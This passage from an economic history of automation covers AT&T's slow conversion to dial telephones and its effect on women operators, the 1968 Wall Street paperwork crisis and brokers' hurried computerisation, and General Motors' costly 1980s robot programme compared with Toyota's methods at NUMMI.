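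Feigenbaum and Gross use the term "integral task" for work like this, on which many other tasks depend. Their model explains why it is hard to automate. Imagine a firm with several activities, each of which uses a task of its own and a task that all of them share. Automating either task reduces the cost of an activity by *α*/2. Using the same method for both, whether by hand or by machine, reduces it by a further *β*, because the two fit together. If the cost would otherwise be 1, the firm has three main options:

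both tasks by hand: 1 − *β*

only the shared task automated: 1 − *α*/2

both tasks automated: 1 − *α* − *β*

Suppose *α* is 0.2 and *β* is 0.15. Doing everything by hand costs 0.85, and automating only the shared task raises the cost to 0.90, so the firm would turn down the machine even if it were free. Automating both tasks cuts the cost to 0.65. But a firm with ten activities would have to make eleven investments instead of one, so it may reasonably wait until the machines are better or cheaper.

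The model shows how this obstacle could have delayed AT&T, but it doesn't measure how large the obstacle was. For much of the time before 1917, the automatic switch was not good enough, and that alone would have been reason to wait. A few independent telephone companies adopted it early, mostly in small rural exchanges. These companies also had to supply dial handsets and teach people to use them, so those changes were manageable on a small scale. Connecting many exchanges in one city was probably harder.

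### Why small exchanges waited

After 1919 AT&T had a working switch and increasingly knew how to install it, but it did not finish converting the rest of its network until 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the delay to the small size of most exchanges. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in their data had at least some dial service, compared with 31 percent of cities ranked 101 to 500 and 7 percent of smaller cities.

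In their account, the cost of manual service depends on the number of possible connections. Let *c* be the yearly cost per possible connection with operators and *c*′ the cost with automatic switches. For a large *Q*, approximately,

yearly saving from dial = (*c* − *c*′) · *Q*² / 2

If the equipment costs *F* a year, dial pays when

*Q* > √(2*F* / (*c* − *c*′))

A city with ten times as many subscribers therefore saves a hundred times as much. For dial to pay in a town half the size of the smallest one where it already does, the equipment would have to cost a quarter as much, or each connection would have to save four times as much. This exaggerates the difference between large and small towns, since a small exchange needs less equipment and so has a lower *F*. But it helps explain why the last towns took so long to get dial, especially as 43.5 percent of Americans still lived in rural areas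 in 1940.

The independent companies' rural exchanges are an exception. They adopted dial partly because small switchboards were hard to staff around the clock, and an automatic switch could work all night. Dial could therefore be worth having in a small town for the better service, even if it saved little labour.

The pace also depended on the managers of AT&T's roughly two dozen regional companies, who decided when to convert each exchange. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, didn't get it until 1939.

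AT&T served almost 80 percent of American telephones by the early 1930s and was the only provider in most cities, so a lack of competition might be a simpler explanation for the delay. But regulators limited its profits to a return on capital, which gave it a reason to buy equipment and then ask for higher prices. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia's change lasted from 1912 to 1991. Both countries had state-run telephone services, so the long delay was not peculiar to AT&T or American regulation. Since neither service was a competitive private business, these cases don't show whether competition would have shortened the delay.

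### What happened to the operators

In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied how the conversions affected women's jobs. They focused on 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, where the whole telephone system usually switched at once. By 1940, 261 of these cities had converted. They compared the change in young women's employment after each conversion with the trend in cities that had not yet converted, adjusting for differences in population.

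They also followed individual operators from one census to the next. Many women changed their surnames when they married, so the economists identified them using family trees that people had built on the genealogy website FamilySearch. They traced about 27,000 operators over ten years and, where possible, compared them with working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhood.

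The number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent after a conversion. These jobs had made up about 2 percent of young women's employment. Because turnover was high, a much larger share, perhaps 10 to 15 percent of women in the most affected generations, may have lost the chance of a first job as an operator.

Women who were already operators did worse than similar women in cities without dial. Ten years later, they were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators, and few had moved to other jobs in the telephone industry or to private switchboards. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working. Among the women still working, those from cities with dial were about 10 points more likely to be in a lower-paid occupation. These effects would probably have been larger if fewer operators had been planning to leave anyway.

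Younger women who entered the labour market later seem to have found other work. After a conversion, more of them became secretaries, typists and restaurant workers, and the increase in these jobs roughly matched the loss of operator jobs. The youngest were more likely to work in restaurants, which paid less. Most of the extra secretarial work was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before, which supports the idea that employers found new uses for the available workers.

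The estimated effect on young women's overall employment was close to zero but not very precise, with a 95 percent range from a fall of about 0.8 percentage points to a rise of 0.9. The lost operator jobs had employed 0.66 percent of all young women in these cities, so it is possible that none of those jobs was replaced. The growth of other occupations makes this unlikely, though employment did fall after conversions in the cities that the Depression hit hardest.

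### Regulators and the congressional hearings

State regulators were already supervising telephone prices when AT&T began to automate, so oversight of prices did not lag behind the change. Regulators could examine the cost of dial service before a conversion, and customers often ended up paying more. Newspapers reported rate increases to pay for installation. But the regulators dealt mainly with prices, and other parts of government took up the issue of jobs.

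In 1933 the Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor published a survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found work in other industries, often after a period of unemployment and for lower pay. Telephone companies had asked local businesses to help find jobs for the displaced operators.

Newspaper reports of job losses continued, and Congress eventually held hearings where AT&T executives faced representatives of the operators' unions. In 1940 Rose Sullivan told the Temporary National Economic Committee that telephone service would be completely mechanised within a few years. At the time, 60 percent of AT&T's telephones had dials, but the company took another 38 years to convert the rest.

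The slow pace gave officials time to study the first conversions while most of the network still used operators. Feigenbaum and Gross mention no law that came out of the hearings to protect or compensate the women who lost their jobs. The long preparation for each exchange probably helped operators more. If 40 percent of them left every year and all were equally likely to go, 36 percent of the original staff would remain after two years and 22 percent after three. A company that filled the vacancies with temporary workers could avoid many dismissals. Turnover did little to protect the older women who had made a career of the job, because they were less likely to leave on their own.

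## Wall Street's paperwork breakdown and the computers that followed

AT&T could take decades to replace its telephone operators because they went on connecting calls well. American stockbrokers had much less time because in 1968 their clerks lost track of who owned which shares. The delays and mistakes became so expensive that firms hurried to buy computers, which some brokers had already used for years. These computers kept the records, but people still did the trading, which computers would take on decades later.

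Wells (2000) argues in *Certificates and Computers* that most brokerage firms had neither the managers nor the money to make such a change smoothly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the industry's federal regulator, reached a similar conclusion in 1971.

### How a share changed hands

In 1968 a shareholder's proof of ownership was a paper certificate. After a sale, the seller had to deliver the signed and notarised certificate to the buyer. The buyer then sent it to the company's transfer agent, usually a large bank, which recorded the new owner and issued a new certificate. Certificates for more than 100 shares were rare, so a buyer of 500 shares usually got five certificates. Companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange had to issue an estimated 100 million new certificates that year.

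Many customers saved some of this work by leaving their certificates with the broker, who held them in the firm's name. The exchange's clearing company also added up each firm's trades at the end of the day, so a broker who had sold 10,000 Ford shares and bought 9,000 had to deliver only 1,000. Most over-the-counter shares, which dealers around the country traded by telephone, had no such system, so each trade needed a separate delivery, usually by post.

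Each firm kept two sets of books, one for cash and one for securities. *Management and Operational Deficiencies*, a chapter of the SEC's *Study of Unsafe and Unsound Practices of Brokers and Dealers* (1971), describes how the securities books worked. Clerks made two entries for every holding, one for the owner and one for the certificate's location. If a customer's 100 General Motors shares were at a bank as collateral for a loan, one entry named the customer and the other the bank. The entries had to balance for each company separately, since 100 spare General Motors shares could not make up for 100 missing Ford shares. The securities books also had to agree with the cash books at the end of each day.

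A single trade could take as many as 68 steps, and a mistake at any of them could spoil it. If clerks get each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake doesn't make another more likely, then

chance of a trade with no mistakes = *p*⁶⁸

Clerks who got 99.9 percent of steps right would complete 93 percent of such trades without a mistake. At 99 percent, they would complete only about half. Many trades took fewer steps, and clerks caught some of their mistakes, but a small drop in accuracy could still leave many more trades with errors.

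### The backlog

About 5 million shares a day changed hands on the New York Stock Exchange in 1965. That year, a study for the exchange forecast that daily volume would reach 10 million by 1975. It reached that level in 1967 and passed 12 million in 1968.

Brokers called it a "fail" when a certificate did not arrive by the deadline, which from February 1968 was five days after the trade. According to the SEC, the exchange's members had about $850 million of undelivered securities at the end of 1966 and $4.1 billion two years later. A flu epidemic and the Christmas holidays contributed to the December peak, but the backlog had been above $3 billion since May. The monthly figures below come from the New York Stock Exchange's *Crisis in the Securities Industry* (1971). They cover trades on that exchange only, but undelivered securities from all markets.

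| Month | Trades a day (thousands) | Shares traded a day (millions) | Undelivered securities ($ billions) | Undelivered for over 30 days ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1968 | 49.9 | 14.8 | 2.67 | 478 |
| July 1968 | 47.2 | 14.3 | 3.68 | 837 |
| December 1968 | 45.4 | 14.9 | 4.13 | 650 |
| August 1969 | 26.5 | 9.6 | 1.40 | 166 |
| December 1969 | 38.9 | 12.4 | 1.84 | 136 |
| February 1971 | 45.7 | 19.5 | 1.80 | 70 |

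The exchanges shortened trading hours to give clerks time to catch up. They closed 90 minutes early for nine days in August 1967 and for six weeks in early 1968, then closed every Wednesday from June until the end of the year. Normal hours did not return until May 1970. The closures did little to reduce the work. The New York exchange was open for 12 percent fewer hours in 1968 than in 1967, but its customers traded 16 percent more shares.

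Brokers also hired more clerks. The exchange estimated in May 1968 that its members employed 28,000, up from 22,000 eighteen months earlier, and needed another 9,000. Many worked ten or twelve hours a day, six or seven days a week, and half of them left each year. One complained of having to "just check numbers, numbers, numbers" without knowing what they were for.

New clerks could make matters worse at first. Wilmer Wright, a management consultant to the industry, said that experienced workers did only about half their usual work while training someone. An office of 100 clerks that took on 20 trainees would do the work of about 90 until the newcomers became useful. Wright also found that brokers made five times as many errors involving money in 1968 as in 1964. Each original error led to at least three more while people tried to correct it.

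In May 1968 the investment firm Lehman Brothers found it held $473 million of securities whose owners it could not identify and owed customers $219 million of securities it could not find. Lehman sorted out all but $7 million of this by the end of the year. Other firms never recovered what they had lost, and poor records made theft harder to notice. The exchange's surveys found 1,755 cases of lost or stolen securities in 1968, compared with 809 in 1970.

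### Computers bought in a hurry

Brokers had sensible reasons for not buying computers earlier. A large one cost up to $1 million, and firms either bought it or signed a long lease. Between the 1880s and the 1960s, trading on the New York exchange never grew for three years in a row. A firm could dismiss its clerks when a boom ended, but it would still have to pay for the computer. The value of waiting, V in the adoption condition, was therefore high.

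By late 1968 the boom had lasted long enough to change brokers' minds, and they saw no other way to clear the backlog. The exchange's members spent $28.5 million on computer systems in 1966, $61.8 million in 1968, and $100 million in each of 1969 and 1970. We can't calculate a 10-to-90 time from these figures because they measure spending rather than the number of firms using computers. According to *Securities Processing* (Blount, 1981), virtually all major brokers had automated order entry by 1981.

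Many of the first attempts went badly. McDonnell & Co., which had more than 50,000 customers, spent $3 million on a system that was due in the summer of 1968 and did not work. By the end of the year the firm had 4,500 errors in customers' accounts and $9 million of securities whose owners it could not identify. A botched computer installation also caused much of the trouble at Lehman.

*Management and Operational Deficiencies* gives other examples. Amott, Baker & Co. moved its bookkeeping to a computer in November 1968 without keeping up the manual records, and by the end of December it had lost all control of its accounts. Another firm let senior clerks go because it expected a computer to replace them. The changeover dragged on, leaving the firm short of experienced clerks and without a working computer.

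Computers could make entries and balance books more reliably than clerks, but only if the existing records were right. Let *b* be the share of records that are already wrong when a firm switches, and *m* the share of the correct ones that the new system spoils. If nobody corrects anything,

share of wrong results = *b* + (1 − *b*) · *m*

Suppose 5 percent of the records are wrong and a computer system introduces errors into 2 percent of the rest. Then 6.9 percent of the results will be wrong. If the system is improved so that it introduces errors into only 0.1 percent, 5.1 percent will still be wrong, because most of the errors were in the records before the computer processed them. Brokers' new software also had its own faults, and each wrong result could be used in another trade. Firms that had stopped keeping manual records had nothing to check the results against.

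Automating a disordered process in haste can therefore multiply its errors, so a quality failure is a strong reason to automate but also a bad time to do it. When people's errors become more expensive, the extra error cost of a machine, E, appears to fall. But those errors also leave bad records, which make the machine's results worse, so a manager who considers only the clerks' mistakes will expect too much from the machine.

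Firms that automated early could also get into trouble. In early 1968 Goodbody & Co., the fourth-largest broker, introduced an electronic system to speed reports of trades to its back office. Time's *Wall Street Speeding It Up* called the system a "trailblazing step". In October 1970 Goodbody's accountants announced that a computer fault had hidden about $7.5 million of the firm's liabilities.

### When the boom ended

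Firms had to pay for computers, clerks and new offices just as their income fell. The number of shares traded on the New York exchange fell by only about 3 percent in 1969 and reached a new record in 1970, so the sharp decline in trading that Wells describes in those years did not occur on the exchange as a whole. Trading fell much further in the smaller markets, where many people had been buying speculative shares, and share prices also dropped.

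The exchange's members earned 21 percent less in commissions in 1969 than in 1968. Their total costs fell by only 3 percent, and their profits before tax and partners' pay fell by 58 percent. They could not cut computer costs through layoffs, and they still needed clerks to untangle the old records.

Many partners then took their money out of their firms. Wells counts more than 100 New York Stock Exchange member firms that closed or merged in 1969 and 1970, about a sixth of the total. The exchange put the number at 129, which would be closer to a fifth.

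Paperwork did not cause all of these losses. The House Special Subcommittee on Investigations' *Review of SEC Records of the Demise of Selected Broker-Dealers* (1971) found no common cause among the failures it examined, which also involved mismanagement and the falling market. But Robert Haack, the exchange's president, estimated that record-keeping problems accounted for more than 90 percent of the cost of liquidating ten failed firms. Only five of the ten had such problems, so firms with bad records were especially expensive to close.

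Computer expertise was not enough to save F.I. duPont, the third-largest brokerage firm. Ross Perot's company, Electronic Data Systems, had a contract to run the firm's computers. Perot took control of the firm in 1971 and put $40 million into it, but he had little experience of the securities business. The firm went bankrupt in 1974, and Perot never got the money back.

### Taking the paper out of the process

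Even a firm with perfect records could not deliver a certificate that another broker had failed to send, and its computer could not move paper certificates. Brokers and banks needed shared systems, which took longer to build than any one firm's bookkeeping system.

One measure was a standard number for each security, the CUSIP number, so that brokers, banks and transfer agents could all identify it the same way. The industry planned to make the numbers mandatory on certificates in stages, starting in 1972.

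A bigger change was the Central Certificate Service, which the New York exchange had begun to organise in 1964. Brokers deposited their certificates in its vault. When one broker sold shares to another, the service changed the entries in its computer and left the paper where it was. This removed most of the delivery steps rather than speeding them up. A committee of banks and brokers also considered machine-readable certificates, but its later studies suggested that a central depository would make them unnecessary.

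The law also had to change, because most states required a paper certificate as proof of ownership. Delivering shares through the service was not legal in every state until 1968. The service started that June with four companies' shares and covered those of about 1,200 by February 1969. It then had computer problems of its own and stopped taking new deposits from March until August.

The backlog fell by two-thirds between December 1968 and August 1969, so the service can't have been the main reason for the first part of the recovery. Fewer trades, more experienced clerks and the exchange's penalties for late delivery are more likely explanations. The service became important in 1970, when it handled 1.6 billion shares. In 1971 its managers estimated that it had cut the number of certificates brokers had to handle by 75 percent. In 1973 the Depository Trust Company took over the work and became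 the industry's central depository.

Over-the-counter trades made up as much as three-quarters of the fails more than 30 days old, but they had no national clearing system until 1972, after the new NASDAQ computer network had linked dealers' offices.

### Too many trades, too few clerks or too many errors

The rise in trading came first, and without it most firms would probably have kept their clerks for some years longer, but the number of trades does not fully explain the breakdown. In February 1971 the New York exchange handled almost exactly as many trades a day as in December 1968, and nearly a third more shares, yet undelivered securities were at less than half their 1968 level. The comparison isn't exact, because over-the-counter trading had fallen, but it suggests that a better-organised industry could have coped with the trading of 1968.

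Some firms did cope. In 1969 Merrill Lynch, the largest broker and the only one that trained managers systematically, was missing securities equal to about 3 percent of its net worth. The figure was 68 percent at Goodbody, which Merrill Lynch took over in 1970, and more than 200 percent at two firms that failed.

Brokers were short of clerks, and members' clerical and administrative costs rose from under $600 million in 1966 to more than $1 billion in 1968. But unlike California's tomato growers, who could harvest more as soon as they added a picker, brokers risked more errors when they added a clerk.

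Errors and bad debts cost members $14 million in 1965, $93 million in 1968 and $108 million in 1969. The Rand Corporation, a research organisation, estimated that late deliveries cost them another $180 million in interest and clerical work in 1968. Members spent only $62 million on computers that year. This spending rose by 62 percent in 1969, when trading was no longer growing, though firms may have signed some of the contracts earlier.

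Quality failure therefore best describes the trigger. Growth in trading caused it, and a shortage of trained clerks made it worse. The boom also gave brokers the confidence to buy computers, a risk they had long been unwilling to take.

### Rules made after the damage

The SEC left most of the work of supervising brokers to the exchanges, which had far more staff and money. This self-regulation had some success in reducing late deliveries. From August 1968, the New York exchange made brokers who were 50 days late buy the missing shares on the market, and it later shortened the limit to 30 days. It also restricted the business of firms with the worst backlogs. Securities undelivered for more than 30 days fell by 84 percent between July 1968 and December 1969, while daily trades fell by only 18 percent.

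The exchange did much worse at dealing with firms that were running out of money. Its rules allowed a firm's debts to be up to 20 times its net capital, roughly the money the firm could raise quickly after paying what it owed. In May 1969 the exchange stopped deducting missing securities from this capital when it first calculated the ratio. By that method Goodbody's debts were 19.8 times its capital, just inside the limit, but deducting the missing securities raised the ratio to about 452.

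Haack later said that enforcing the rules literally would probably have put "half of Wall Street out of business". The exchange had not promised to rescue customers, but it used its own trust fund to do so, and it could not afford to close every weak firm. It eventually committed about $75 million to protecting customers of failed firms. The exchange had a reason to be lenient because it both judged whether firms were sound and bore much of the cost when they were not.

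The table measures each official response from August 1967, when the exchanges first cut their trading hours.

| Response | Date | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly reports on undelivered securities | April 1968 | 8 months |
| Securities Investor Protection Act | December 1970 | 3 years 4 months |
| SEC study of unsafe practices | December 1971 | 4 years 4 months |
| Securities Acts Amendments | June 1975 | 7 years 10 months |

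If we count instead from late 1968, when most firms were turning to computers, oversight came about two years later with the 1970 law and six and a half years later with the 1975 amendments.

The 1970 law created a corporation to compensate customers of failed brokers for up to $50,000 each, including no more than $20,000 for cash. The industry funded it through levies, and the Treasury backed it with a $1 billion credit line. The law also gave the SEC clear authority over brokers' capital and required it to report on what had gone wrong.

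The resulting study listed 14 unsafe practices, including bringing in new technology without adequate preparation and abandoning old records before the new computer system had been shown to work. The 21 corrective measures at the front of the study dealt mostly with capital, reporting and the handling of securities. None required a broker to test a new system or keep the old records going alongside it. One required a quarterly count of all securities, which would help to expose a failed changeover, but only after it had happened.

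The SEC also asked Congress for power over depositories and transfer agents and more control over the exchanges' rules. Congress granted most of this in the 1975 amendments and told the SEC to help create a national system for completing trades. By then the Depository Trust Company had been running for two years.

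## General Motors' robots and the Japanese threat in the 1980s

General Motors (GM), then the world's largest carmaker, bought robots because Japanese companies were taking its customers, whereas Wall Street's brokers had bought computers because their clerks could not keep up. After oil prices jumped in 1973, many Americans wanted small cars that used less fuel. In 1979 a small Japanese car cost about $1,500 less to make than a similar American one, and Japanese cars were also more reliable. GM's share of American car and light-truck sales fell from 46 percent in 1979 to just over 35 percent in 1991 (Taylor, 1992, *Can GM Remodel Itself?*).

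GM's managers were slow to accept that they had a problem. *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors* (Helper and Henderson, 2014) describes how managers attributed Japan's success to low wages and poor working conditions throughout the 1970s. Some dismissed figures on Toyota's higher productivity as wrong or misleading. Roger Smith, who became chief executive in 1981, took the threat seriously but still saw it as a labour-cost problem, according to the Tuck School of Business' *GM and the Great Automation Solution*. He told the United Auto Workers union that each extra dollar in wages made "a thousand more robots start looking more practical".

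GM used far more labour per car than Toyota. In 1986 its plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, needed 31 hours of work to assemble a car, after adjustments for differences between the cars, while Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan needed 16. Framingham's cars also had 130 assembly defects per 100, compared with 45 at Takaoka, which cheaper labour would not have fixed. Much of the difference came from how the two companies organised work. A GM worker repeated one narrow task about once a minute and left quality to inspectors at the end of the line. Toyota trained each worker to do six to eight jobs and expected anyone who saw a fault to pull a cord for help, stopping the line if necessary.

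### Where the money went

Published totals for GM's spending range from $40 billion (Weber 2008, in *GM Centennial*) to $90 billion. They cover different periods and different kinds of spending, but writers often describe all of it as spending on automation.

| Amount ($ billions) | Period | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1980s | A programme of capital spending | Weber |
| More than 45 | 1980–85 | Acquisitions and automation | Helper and Henderson |
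| 45 | 1980 to 1986 | Spending on the car business | GM's finance chief, quoted by Tuck |
| 34.7 | 1986–89 | Planned capital spending | GM's finance chief, quoted by Tuck |
| 77 | 1980s | New plants and equipment | Taylor |
| 90 | 1980s | Plants, equipment and acquisitions | Taylor |

The finance chief's two figures add up to about $80 billion, close to Taylor's $77 billion for the whole decade. Most of the remaining $13 billion in Taylor's larger total went on buying Hughes Aircraft for $5.2 billion and Ross Perot's Electronic Data Systems for $2.5 billion. The two $45 billion figures cover nearly the same years, but one is said to include acquisitions and the other to exclude them.

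Lean Blog's *GM Spent $90 Billion on Automation* (2016) is therefore wrong to count the full $90 billion as automation, and even $77 billion is too high. The Los Angeles Times' *GM will spend $9 billion in capital outlays this year* (1985) reports that when Smith announced the spending, he said most of it was for plants and products. About $1.5 billion of it was for Europe. A carmaker has to buy presses, paint shops and tools for new models whether or not it buys robots, and none of the totals separates this spending from spending on automation.

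GM was already using robots before the 1980s. Its plant in Lordstown, Ohio, had 26 of them in 1970, and machines there did more than 90 percent of the body welding. But the whole company had only 302 robots in 1980. In 1984 it announced a plan to have 14,000 by the end of the decade, which meant average growth of 47 percent a year over the ten years from 1980. Because the 14,000 was a target, it can't be used to calculate a 10-to-90 time.

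### The Hamtramck plant

GM opened its showpiece plant in Detroit in 1985, on the site of Poletown, a neighbourhood bulldozed four years earlier. The plant was to employ 4,500 people and 260 robots and build 60 luxury cars an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Poletown Becomes Just a Memory* (1985). *GM's Plants*, a student project, reports that the plant cost $500 million and had 50 automated guided vehicles, driverless carts that moved parts and cars around the building.

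Susumu Uchikawa, an adviser from Toyota, had warned GM that it was putting too much untested automation into a new plant with a new workforce. He was right. The guided vehicles wandered off course. Robots could not tell one model from another and fitted Buick bumpers to Cadillacs. GM had to send cars to an old Cadillac plant for repainting. The line stopped for hours while technicians looked for software errors.

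The best-known story is that the robots painted each other. IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* attributes it to Maryann Keller, a car-industry analyst who described what she saw at the plant. In a comment on Lean Blog, an engineer who worked with the plant in the late 1980s wrote that some spray might have landed on neighbouring robots, but he doubted that they had turned their spray guns on each other.

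Hamtramck was still running at about half its capacity a year after it opened. Like the brokers with their computers, GM had to pay for the machines whether or not it had enough work for them. Let *M* again be the yearly cost of the machines, *N* the number of cars the plant can build in a year, *u* the share of that capacity it uses, and *s* the wages the machines save on each car. Then

machine cost per car = *M* / (*u* · *N*)

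and the machines pay only if

*u* > *M* / (*s* · *N*)

Suppose the machines cost $60 million a year and cut wages by $300 a car, in a plant that can build 240,000 cars a year. At full capacity the machines cost $250 a car, so GM saves $50 on each one. At half capacity they cost $500 a car, and GM loses $200 on each one. The plant has to run at 83 percent of capacity to break even, and higher still if GM has to hire people to look after the machines. Robert Lutz, who was an executive at several carmakers, said that GM had replaced assembly workers with technicians who cost much more.

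Hamtramck did improve. Larry Tibbitts, its manager, said that simply removing the unproved and misapplied technology had raised production. Faults per car fell by 73 percent between 1986 and 1991, which he credited mostly to employee involvement. But Taylor reports that, up to January 1992, the plant had used on average little more than half its capacity. By then GM's falling sales were probably as much a cause as the machines, although the paint system was again delaying a new model.

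By late 1986, two of GM's newest plants employed more people and were less productive than many of its American competitors' older factories, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants*. GM had planned to build its next family cars on guided vehicles instead of a moving line, but it went back to a conventional line when the software fell behind schedule. An axle factory in Saginaw, Michigan, was meant to run one shift a day with no hourly workers, but it never did, and GM closed it in 1992.

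GM's board was responsible for checking whether the robots were worth the money. By 1985, internal reports showed that Japan's cost advantage had not changed after four years of heavy spending, but the board kept approving Smith's plans. In 1986 the finance chief pointed out that the $34.7 billion GM planned to spend by 1989 would have been enough to buy both Toyota and Nissan. GM began to cut back that year, mainly because it was short of cash. The outside directors did not force out a chief executive until 1992, when they removed Smith's successor, Robert Stempel.

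### The same workers under different management

GM already had evidence that it could close much of the gap without a fully automated factory. In 1983 GM and Toyota agreed to reopen a plant in Fremont, California, that GM had closed the year before. Fremont had been one of GM's worst plants, where often more than 20 percent of workers were absent without leave. The new company, New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI), hired about 85 percent of its first 2,200 hourly workers from the old plant, including all the union leaders. Toyota ran the factory and designed the car, which GM sold as the Chevrolet Nova.

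In 1986 John Krafcik, a researcher at MIT, compared NUMMI, where he had worked as an engineer, with three other plants. He adjusted the labor hours for the size of the car, its optional equipment, the number of welds, how automated the welding was, and the length of workers' breaks. MacDuffie and Pil (2012) describe how this comparison grew into an international study.

| Plant | Hours per car | Hours per car, adjusted | Consumer Reports reliability score (higher is better) |
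|---|---|---|---|
| GM Framingham | 40.7 | 30.8 | 2.1–3.0 |
| GM Fremont, 1978 | 43.1 | 29.1 | 2.6–3.0 |
| NUMMI | 20.8 | 19.6 | 3.6–3.8 |
| Toyota Takaoka | 18.0 | 18.0 | 3.8–4.0 |

NUMMI needed a third fewer hours per car than the old Fremont plant, and its cars were almost as reliable as those from Japan. In 1989 its customers reported 117 problems per 100 cars in the first 90 days, compared with an average of 151 for all cars sold in the United States. NUMMI had 170 robots in its body shop, but one of GM's managers there judged it 10 to 20 percent less automated than a typical GM plant for compact cars.

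Toyota's management wasn't the only reason for the improvement. The Nova was based on a Corolla that Toyota was already building and had designed to be easy to assemble. The workers had also been unemployed for a long time and were afraid of losing their jobs again. George Nano, who led the union's bargaining committee, accepted that this had made them more open to Toyota's methods. But he pointed out that many other plants had closed and laid people off without improving, because their managers went on as before.

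NUMMI was also not a commercial success at first. The Nova sold poorly, the plant ran at less than 60 percent of capacity in 1988, and it had not broken even by 1991. The factory's efficiency did not make people buy the car, though having fewer expensive machines must have made the idle capacity less costly.

### Robots were not the mistake

The international study suggests it is too simple to say that GM should have changed its management and left the robots alone. *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High-Performance Manufacturing* (MacDuffie and Krafcik, 1992) compared 62 plants that made ordinary cars. It classed plants as "lean" if they kept small stocks of parts, had little space for repairs, and trained and trusted their workers to solve problems, and as traditional mass producers if they did not. A plant counted as highly automated if machines did more than about 24 percent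 of the production steps.

| Type of plant | Hours per car | Defects per 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional, less automated | 41 | 104 |
| Traditional, highly automated | 30 | 79 |
| Lean, less automated | 35 | 73 |
| Lean, highly automated | 22 | 49 |

MacDuffie and Krafcik concluded that a plant has to be lean to use a lot of automation effectively. The averages only partly support this. Highly automated plants needed fewer hours per car than less automated ones, by 11 hours in the traditional group and 13 in the lean group. They also had fewer defects, by about the same margin in both groups. Automation therefore seems to have gone with better results almost everywhere, and a traditional plant with few machines might have saved more hours by buying robots than by becoming lean. The comparison between buying robots and becoming lean is shaky, because very few plants were both lean and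 less automated.

Better support for their conclusion comes from the plants that did best on both hours and defects. Machines did 36 percent of the steps at these plants, not much more than the 32 percent at plants that were fast but made many defects. For lean organisation, however, the first group scored 82 out of 100 and the second scored 35. MacDuffie and Krafcik also observed that the most successful companies had usually become lean before they automated.

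The study counts hours but not the cost of the machines that saved them. A traditional plant could therefore use robots to cut its hours and still lose money, which is roughly what happened to GM. Taylor blames poor training and cars that GM had not designed for robots to assemble. Ford bought robots too, but *Ford's Approach*, another student project, argues that GM tried to do too much too quickly for its managers and workers to master the equipment. By about 1991, GM's own analysis showed that its plants needed 35.7 hours per car and Ford's needed 21.6. At $31.50 an hour, GM spent about $440 more per car on labor than Ford, whose workers belonged to the same union.

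### Why GM didn't learn from NUMMI

GM had joined NUMMI partly to learn how Toyota worked. The Federal Trade Commission approved the venture on terms that let GM place only a few people there, and GM sent 16 managers for three years. But what they learned was not secret, and Helper and Henderson examine why GM took more than twenty years to use it consistently.

One reason is that GM's leaders thought Toyota's advantage was in its equipment. A vice president told one manager to photograph every square inch of NUMMI and make his own plant look the same. The manager knew at once this was hopeless, because he could not photograph a good relationship between workers and their bosses.

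Helper and Henderson think trust was the harder problem. Toyota relied on what economists call relational contracts, which are understandings that nobody can fully write down in advance or enforce in court. People keep them only because they expect to go on dealing with each other. For example, workers could stop the assembly line by pulling a cord above it. Stopping the line could cost $10,000 a minute in lost profit on a popular model, so managers had to trust workers not to pull the cord for a rest. Workers had to trust managers not to punish them for pulling it.

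The usual way to model such a promise is to compare what someone gains by breaking it once with what they lose afterwards. Let *D* be the gain from breaking it, *C* the yearly value of continued cooperation, and *δ* the weight given to next year compared with this year, which is smaller if the plant may not survive. Keeping the promise pays when

*D* < *C* · *δ* / (1 − *δ*)

Suppose that workers suggest ways to save labour, and GM could gain $10 million by breaking its promise not to use their ideas to lay people off. Their future cooperation is worth $2 million a year. If *δ* is 0.9, that cooperation is worth $18 million in total, and GM should keep its promise. If the plant's future becomes doubtful and *δ* falls to 0.8, the cooperation is worth only $8 million, which is less than GM would gain from layoffs, so workers have good reason to expect them. A competitive threat can therefore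 make a company want to change while making its promises harder to believe.

GM's workers had plenty of reasons to doubt management's promises. In 1984 the company proposed more teamwork, and then a leaked memo suggested that it planned to use the new contract to cut jobs. Some plants installed the cord, but workers who pulled it were shouted at. When a parts plant in Trenton, New Jersey, asked for suggestions, workers submitted a great many, but management had not assigned anyone to read them. NUMMI had made its promises more believable by keeping them even when that was expensive. During the poor sales of 1987 and 1988, it laid nobody off and instead sent workers to classes or had them improve the production process.

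GM's heavy losses in 1991 convinced most of the company that it had to change. In response, GM announced 74,000 job cuts and soon demanded drastic price reductions from its suppliers. Toyota's methods spread gradually through GM, largely because managers trained at NUMMI and at Saturn, GM's experimental small-car company, moved to other plants. The methods were not broadly in place until well into the 2000s, and GM went bankrupt in 2009.

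### Other companies under threat

GM is a single case, and a famous failure. Economists have studied many more firms that faced competition from China, which joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. In a 2016 paper, Nicholas Bloom, Mirko Draca and John Van Reenen followed firms in 12 European countries from 1996 to 2007. They compared firms in industries where Chinese imports grew quickly with firms in industries where they grew slowly. They also used the removal of limits on Chinese textile and clothing imports as a test. Governments had set those limits long before, so European firms' recent technology could not have caused the rise in imports that followed.

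Firms that faced more Chinese competition took out more patents, bought more computers per worker and became more productive. Jobs also moved from less advanced firms to more advanced ones. Together these changes accounted for about 14 percent of the improvement in European technology between 2000 and 2007, with about half of that coming from each. So part of the improvement came from the decline of firms that did not modernise, much as California's tomato harvest mechanised partly because small growers gave up. Douglas Campbell and Karsten Mau argued in 2021 that the result for patents did not hold under some reasonable changes to the analysis.

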